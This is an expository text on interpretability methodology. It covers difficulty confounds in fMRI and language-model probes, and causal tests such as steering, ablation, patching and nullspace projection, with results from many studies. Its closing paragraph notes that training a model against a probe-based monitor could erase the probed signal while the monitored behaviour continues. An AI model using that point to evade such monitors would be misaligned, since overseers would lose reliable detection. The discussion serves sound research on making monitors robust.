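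### The dispute over reaction time in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated difficulty as a confound well before it became an issue for language models. They fit classifiers to brain scans much as others fit probes to activations. In the early 2010s, several groups reported that they could predict from prefrontal cortex activity which of two rules a person was using to assign responses to stimuli. Conventional analyses, which compare average activity between conditions, often showed no difference.

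Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, proposed that the classifiers might be detecting difficulty. Discover's *fMRI*, a magazine article about the study, illustrates this with two tasks, imagining apples and imagining bananas, where some people find apples harder and others find bananas harder. A brain region that is more active during any hard task will then respond differently to the two tasks in each person, but in opposite directions in different people. A conventional analysis averages the responses across people, so the differences cancel and it finds no difference between the tasks. A classifier fitted to each person separately can use a difference in either direction, so its accuracy is above chance for everyone and stays above chance when averaged across people.

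Todd and colleagues tested the idea on new scans of people following two rules that were about equally difficult on average. Standard decoding seemed to detect the rules in prefrontal regions, while the conventional analysis showed no effect. The decoding result disappeared after they used regression to control for each person's reaction times.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied with their own data in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*. They removed the effect of reaction time in two ways, and each made a negligible difference to how well they could decode the rules. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* (2019) also regressed out reaction time for each person. Decoding accuracy in the parietal cortex was still 54.61%, about the same as without the correction. In the auditory cortex, which the task did not involve, it was 49.64%.

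#### A bias in the correction

Snoek and colleagues argued that the results disagreed because Todd and colleagues had fitted their regression on the whole dataset, which can lower accuracy even when the brain encodes the rule. Woolgar and colleagues had instead included reaction time in the model that estimates brain activity from the raw scans, and found widespread decoding.

Their evidence for the bias came partly from the 217 brain scans described earlier, with brain size as the confound for gender. Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 or 0.65, depending on the type of tissue used to measure it. On its own, it predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.81 or 0.78, where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a chance level of 0.5 in this study. They compared three ways of handling it:

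| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropping participants | Often better than with no correction |
| Regression on the whole dataset | Below chance for every analysis of one type of scan and some of the other |
| Regression within training folds | Worse than with no correction, but above chance in every analysis (p < 0.001) |

The below-chance scores show that the bias occurs in real data, but it is unclear whether it explains the result of Todd and colleagues, because Snoek and colleagues did not reanalyse those scans. The size of the bias depends on how strongly reaction time correlated with the rule in each person and on how many measurements the classifier used. It is also possible that reaction time drove the decoding in one dataset but not in the others. The later studies show that rules can be decoded when reaction time is not responsible, but not what the classifier detected in the earlier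 scans.

In the final version of their paper, Snoek and colleagues conclude that regression within folds was the only method they tested that appeared to control for confounds properly. Their objection to dropping participants rests partly on an extreme case, which they chose from 1,000 simulated datasets because it showed the largest effect. Dropping participants from that dataset raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801, and the classifier had misclassified about 75% of those dropped but only 20% of those kept.

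#### Lessons for probes

The warning about folds also applies to language models, because regression on the whole dataset does the most harm when there are far more measurements than samples. The brain scans had more than 100,000 measurements for 217 people, and a probing study typically has thousands of dimensions for a few hundred problems.

The argument about reaction time applies only partly to language models. Brain scans measure blood flow, which builds up over seconds, so a slower response can produce a stronger signal even if the brain is doing nothing different. A language model passes every prompt token through the same layers, so the activation at the last prompt token cannot reflect extra time spent on a hard problem. For activations averaged over a written solution, the closest equivalent of reaction time is the number of tokens in it, which a researcher can include in the regression.

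When a study probes several models, the difficulty ratings in the regression have to include each model's own failure rates, because an average over a panel of models can hide confounding. Suppose 75% of the case-analysis problems and 25% of the others are hard for model A, and the percentages are reversed for model B. Averaged over the two models, both kinds of problem are equally hard, so a balance table based on that average would show no confounding. Yet probes fitted separately to each model could both reach 75% accuracy by detecting difficulty, since the probe for model B would learn to label easy problems "case analysis".

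## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Controls for difficulty can show that a probe detects case analysis itself, but not that the model uses this information when it writes a solution. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs by adding a direction (steering), removing one (ablation), or copying in an activation from another prompt (patching).

### A stored property with no effect

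Suppose one layer stores two numbers for each of the 400 problems. The first, c, is 1 if the problem needs case analysis and 0 otherwise. The second, d, is 1 if the problem is hard and 0 if it is easy. Suppose also that later layers set the length of the solution to

200 + 600d + 0c tokens.

A linear probe can read c perfectly, but changing c never changes the solution. Yet c predicts the solution's length, because 75% of the case-analysis problems are hard. Their solutions average 650 tokens, compared with 350 for the others. A property can therefore be decodable and correlate with the model's behaviour without affecting it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal.

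Real networks also store information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A small nonlinear probe still identified tense in other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 80% to 83%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy was only 60% to 63% when the vectors started from random values.

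### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher picks a layer and a direction v of length 1, and replaces the activation at the chosen tokens with

h′ = h + αv.

The later layers then run as usual. The researcher tries several strengths α, positive and negative, and compares the outputs with those of the unsteered model.

Random directions of the same length as the probe's are the basic control, because adding any large vector to the activations can change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of "social" events in a model's stories by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at twice that strength. The probe's direction had much larger effects. At the lower strength, it raised the rate by 23.70 points or lowered it by 17.78, depending on its sign, compared with the random direction. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering along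 random directions also made some larger Qwen models drift towards English. A single random direction is a weak control, since another might have a different effect. Lugoloobi and Russell used no random directions when they steered along difficulty, while Sahoo and colleagues used 20 when they steered along types of reasoning.

Researchers also need to check that the steered text still makes sense. At one setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the automatic measure of success was 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more.

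None of these checks removes a confound. In the constructed case, the difference of class means is 1 for c and 0.5 for d. Adding this difference to the activations lengthens the solution by 600 × 0.5 = 300 tokens, which looks like an effect of case analysis but comes entirely from difficulty. If the researcher first matches the two groups on difficulty, the difference for d is zero and the effect disappears.

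#### Why probe weights can steer badly

A probe's weights also cancel noise. Suppose one dimension of the activation equals the property plus some noise, and a second contains only that noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The property changes only the first dimension, but steering along the probe's weights also changes the second, and a push of length 1 moves the first by only 0.71.

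Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between a noise-cancelling probe and the difference of class means in three models. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but directions in between were stronger than either. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 reduced a model's average tool use to 1.235, compared with 0.235 for the difference of means and 1.680 for a random direction. Some of the extra strength of the difference of means could come from confounds.

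*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that the model responds to strongly. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The original probes had therefore relied partly on directions with little influence on the output.

A failed attempt to steer with a probe's weights is weak evidence that the model does not use the property. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, including the probe's weights and the difference of means. The outputs changed, but not in the intended way, and the evaluations were small. A successful attempt is also limited evidence that the model uses the property, because the model may respond to a change in its activations that would never occur in normal use.

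The best layer for probing may be the wrong one for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) suggests that a probe works best once a property is fully formed, while steering works best in earlier layers, before the model's output word is fixed. This explanation fitted two models but not a third, in which steering worked best in late layers.

### Ablation

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

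h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

After an ablation meant to remove the probed property from a layer, researchers often take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model depends on the property, and no drop as evidence that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the property.

*Refit the Probe* tested whether ablating the direction a probe reads removes the label from the activations, by fitting a new probe to the ablated activations. The new probes did as well as the old ones. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after ablation in one transformer, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another model. For example, if an activation stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy, ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second copy. Whether the model fails after ablation depends on which copy its later layers use, so neither failure nor success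 shows whether it needs y.

Iterative nullspace projection fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until new probes do no better than chance. The researcher then removes all these directions from the running model and compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

*Refit the Probe* did this for small four-layer models trained on three tasks. In the Parity task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Removing a single direction cost the models at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy on Parity and on a second task. Removing many directions gave these results on Parity, averaged over four training runs:

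| Model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Above-chance task accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 77.9% | 2.4% |

The Mamba-2 result is the clearest, because a new probe was near chance (50%) and the model lost nearly all its accuracy. The LSTM lost about as much accuracy, but a new probe was still 85.9% accurate. By the paper's argument, that loss cannot show that the LSTM needs the information, since most of it was still there. In one of the four Mamba runs, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy but did not reduce the model's accuracy, so that model did not need linearly decodable parity at that layer.

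The probed label was also the answer the models had to give, and most of the Parity tests used the last layer, so the models very likely needed the information there. Removing one direction still had little effect, which is a convincing example of the usual method failing. It is less clear how often the method would fail for a property that is not the model's output, such as case analysis.

Two technical details can also invalidate an ablation. If the probe was fitted on standardised activations, its weights must be divided by each dimension's standard deviation before they apply to the original activations. Dividing gives large weights to dimensions that barely vary, and removing the resulting direction may do almost nothing. The probe must also read the same activation vector that the ablation changes. Some software returns the last layer's activation after a normalisation step, while the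 ablation changes it before that step.

#### Removing too much

Removing hundreds of directions can damage information unrelated to the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the comparison with random directions for this reason. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated its experiments on BERT with three ways of removing grammatical information. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the class averages. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any removal. Each cell below gives its accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing as many random directions:

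| Property removed | Iterative projection (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For the first two properties, iterative projection did less damage than removing random directions, so the large drops it caused are not evidence that BERT uses grammar. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and did much more damage than removing random ones.

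A second control attaches the true labels to the altered activations. If performance fell because the property was missing, this should restore it. After grammatical relations were removed, the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% with iterative projection, which had also removed other information.

### Patching

To patch an activation, a researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves the activation at one layer and token, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on a target prompt. If the output changes to what the source prompt would produce, the copied activation is sufficient for that change. Barez and colleagues distinguish this from ablation, which tests whether information is necessary.

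A full patch also copies everything else in the activation, including difficulty and topic. To test the probed direction alone, the researcher can change only the part of the activation along it:

h′ = h + [(h_source − h)·ŵ]ŵ.

The source should differ from the target in the property and as little else as possible, like the earlier pair of equations that differ only in the condition x < 3. A patch from a different prompt with the same label is a control and should have little effect. A positive result can still mislead. *Refit the Probe* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a few directions altered the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

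*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a well-matched control. For each question, the researchers copied activations from the model's written reasoning into a direct-answer run. They averaged the activations that produced the right answer, and separately averaged those that did not. They then rotated the last prompt activation towards one of the averages, keeping its length. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 80% with the successful average and fell to 9% with the unsuccessful one. Both averages came from the same reasoning and layer, so the size of the change to the activation cannot explain the difference.

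The researchers selected the successful activations because they led to the right answer, so some of the gain came from the selection itself. The activations may simply have contained the answer to that particular question. When the researchers used one average direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%, so they found no sign of a general direction for solving the task.

### Difficulty and the path of activations

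Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether decodable difficulty explains how activations move as a model reasons. They measured the directness of this movement by dividing the distance between the first and last activations by the length of the path between them. Longer texts automatically have less direct paths, so they used regression to correct for text length. After this correction, harder programming problems had more direct paths in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a correlation of 0.4829 between difficulty and directness at one layer.

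This correlation barely changed when the researchers removed the difficulty probe's direction or any of 100 random directions. They then used iterative projection, and after three rounds the share of variance in difficulty that a probe could explain had fallen from 0.215 to 0.012, but the correlation was still 0.4828. On maths problems, six rounds reduced the explained variance from 0.295 to 0.017, and the correlation went from 0.1734 to 0.1737.

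This shows that the link between difficulty and directness does not lie in the removed directions. Gjølbye and colleagues edited saved activations rather than the running model, so the result doesn't rule out that the model uses those directions. Each activation has 3,584 dimensions, so removing a few directions would hardly change the distances unless the path ran mostly along them. If the model had used decodable difficulty early on to choose an approach, the saved path would still reflect that choice after the edit.

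The researchers also steered the running model along the difficulty direction, a random direction and a direction at right angles to the probe's. None had a consistent effect on the correlation, and reasoning length stayed within 5%. However, the measurement was very noisy. At a steering strength of zero, all three conditions are the same unsteered model, but their correlations were 0.526, 0.372 and 0.324, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the tests are jointly inconsistent with a causal role for the direction, which is a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports.

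### A pre-registered test of reasoning length

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* includes a more precise steering experiment, planned in advance. The paper's difficulty probe predicts how long Qwen3.5-4B will reason about a problem. The researchers shifted the activations of all prompt tokens at layer 15 by two standard deviations along the probe's direction, and the model then solved 60 problems twice in each condition.

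| Push | Change in later probe readings | Change in log reasoning length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards longer reasoning | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to 0.111) |
| Towards shorter reasoning | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to 0.113) |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to 0.167) |

If reasoning length had followed the probe's readings, the model's reasoning would have been about 30% to 45% longer with the first push than with the second. The interval for the actual difference runs from 9% shorter to 12% longer, which rules out an effect of that size. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the pushes had not damaged the model.

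The change in the later readings is less informative than it seems. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 15 tends to remain there, and later probes can detect it even if the model ignores it. The probe's direction may also be poor for steering, for the reasons above. The researchers note that they tested one direction at one layer and one strength in one model, while the probe draws on 20 to 50 directions. They contrast their result with that of Sheng and colleagues, whose direction for reasoning length did change how long the model reasoned. The model may therefore still use difficulty to set the length of its reasoning, in a form that the added vector did not affect.

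### Grammar probes and behaviour in 32 models

Without intervening, researchers can test whether models with better probe scores also behave better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, did this for grammar in 32 models. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, then used the 67,000 sentence pairs of the BLiMP benchmark to test whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one.

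None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted accuracy on the whole benchmark. The best fit explained about 5% of the variance between models (p = 0.117). Only one of 13 grammatical topics showed a significant relationship between probe score and accuracy, and only for two of the probes. A control probe for word similarity, which should not depend on grammar, also predicted accuracy on one of the grammatical tests. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the one positive result with caution.

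They also compared whether the probe found the relevant grammatical link with whether the model chose the right sentence, using individual sentences from four difficult tests. On three of the tests, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated outcomes that are each right half the time would match 50% of the time.

These results make probe scores a poor guide to which models handle grammar well, but they do not show that the models ignore the information the probes read. All 32 models could use it equally well and differ in accuracy for other reasons. A strong correlation between probe scores and accuracy would not have shown that the models use the information either, since a better model may improve on both measures for unrelated reasons.

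### When prediction is enough

A probe can be useful even if the model never uses what the probe detects. The probe in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* predicts whether a model's correct answer will survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradiction. It was right in 28 of 34 cases, while a fixed prediction for each model was right in 18 and a method based on problem length was right in 24. The failed steering experiment doesn't make the probe's predictions less accurate.

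Such a probe needs testing on the kind of data it will be used on. On problems from MATH, its AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.346, so easier problems were now less robust. Steering could not have revealed this, because the relationship between difficulty and robustness had changed, regardless of how the model used difficulty.

Sadeghi and Becker used one direction to predict whether a model could answer a factual question and another to steer it towards answering "I don't know". In Llama, steering raised abstentions by 44 percentage points on questions that the model had answered wrongly and was uncertain about, compared with 7 points for a random direction. It also raised them by 7 points on questions the model had answered correctly. When they steered only where the probe predicted that the model could not answer, this unwanted increase fell to 2 points and 65% of the benefit remained. For this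 to work, the steering direction had to affect the model's answers, but the model did not have to use what the probe read.

A study needs an intervention to claim that the model relies on case analysis, that a particular layer contributes to the decision, that changing a direction will change the model's behaviour, or that the model behaves as it does because it has recognised a test. It can claim without one that a probe predicts failures, that the probe beats a question-only baseline, or that case analysis can be decoded after controlling for difficulty.

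The distinction also matters for a monitor if developers later train the model to keep the probe's score low. In the constructed case, training could erase c without changing any solution, so the monitor would stop working while the behaviour it was meant to detect continued.
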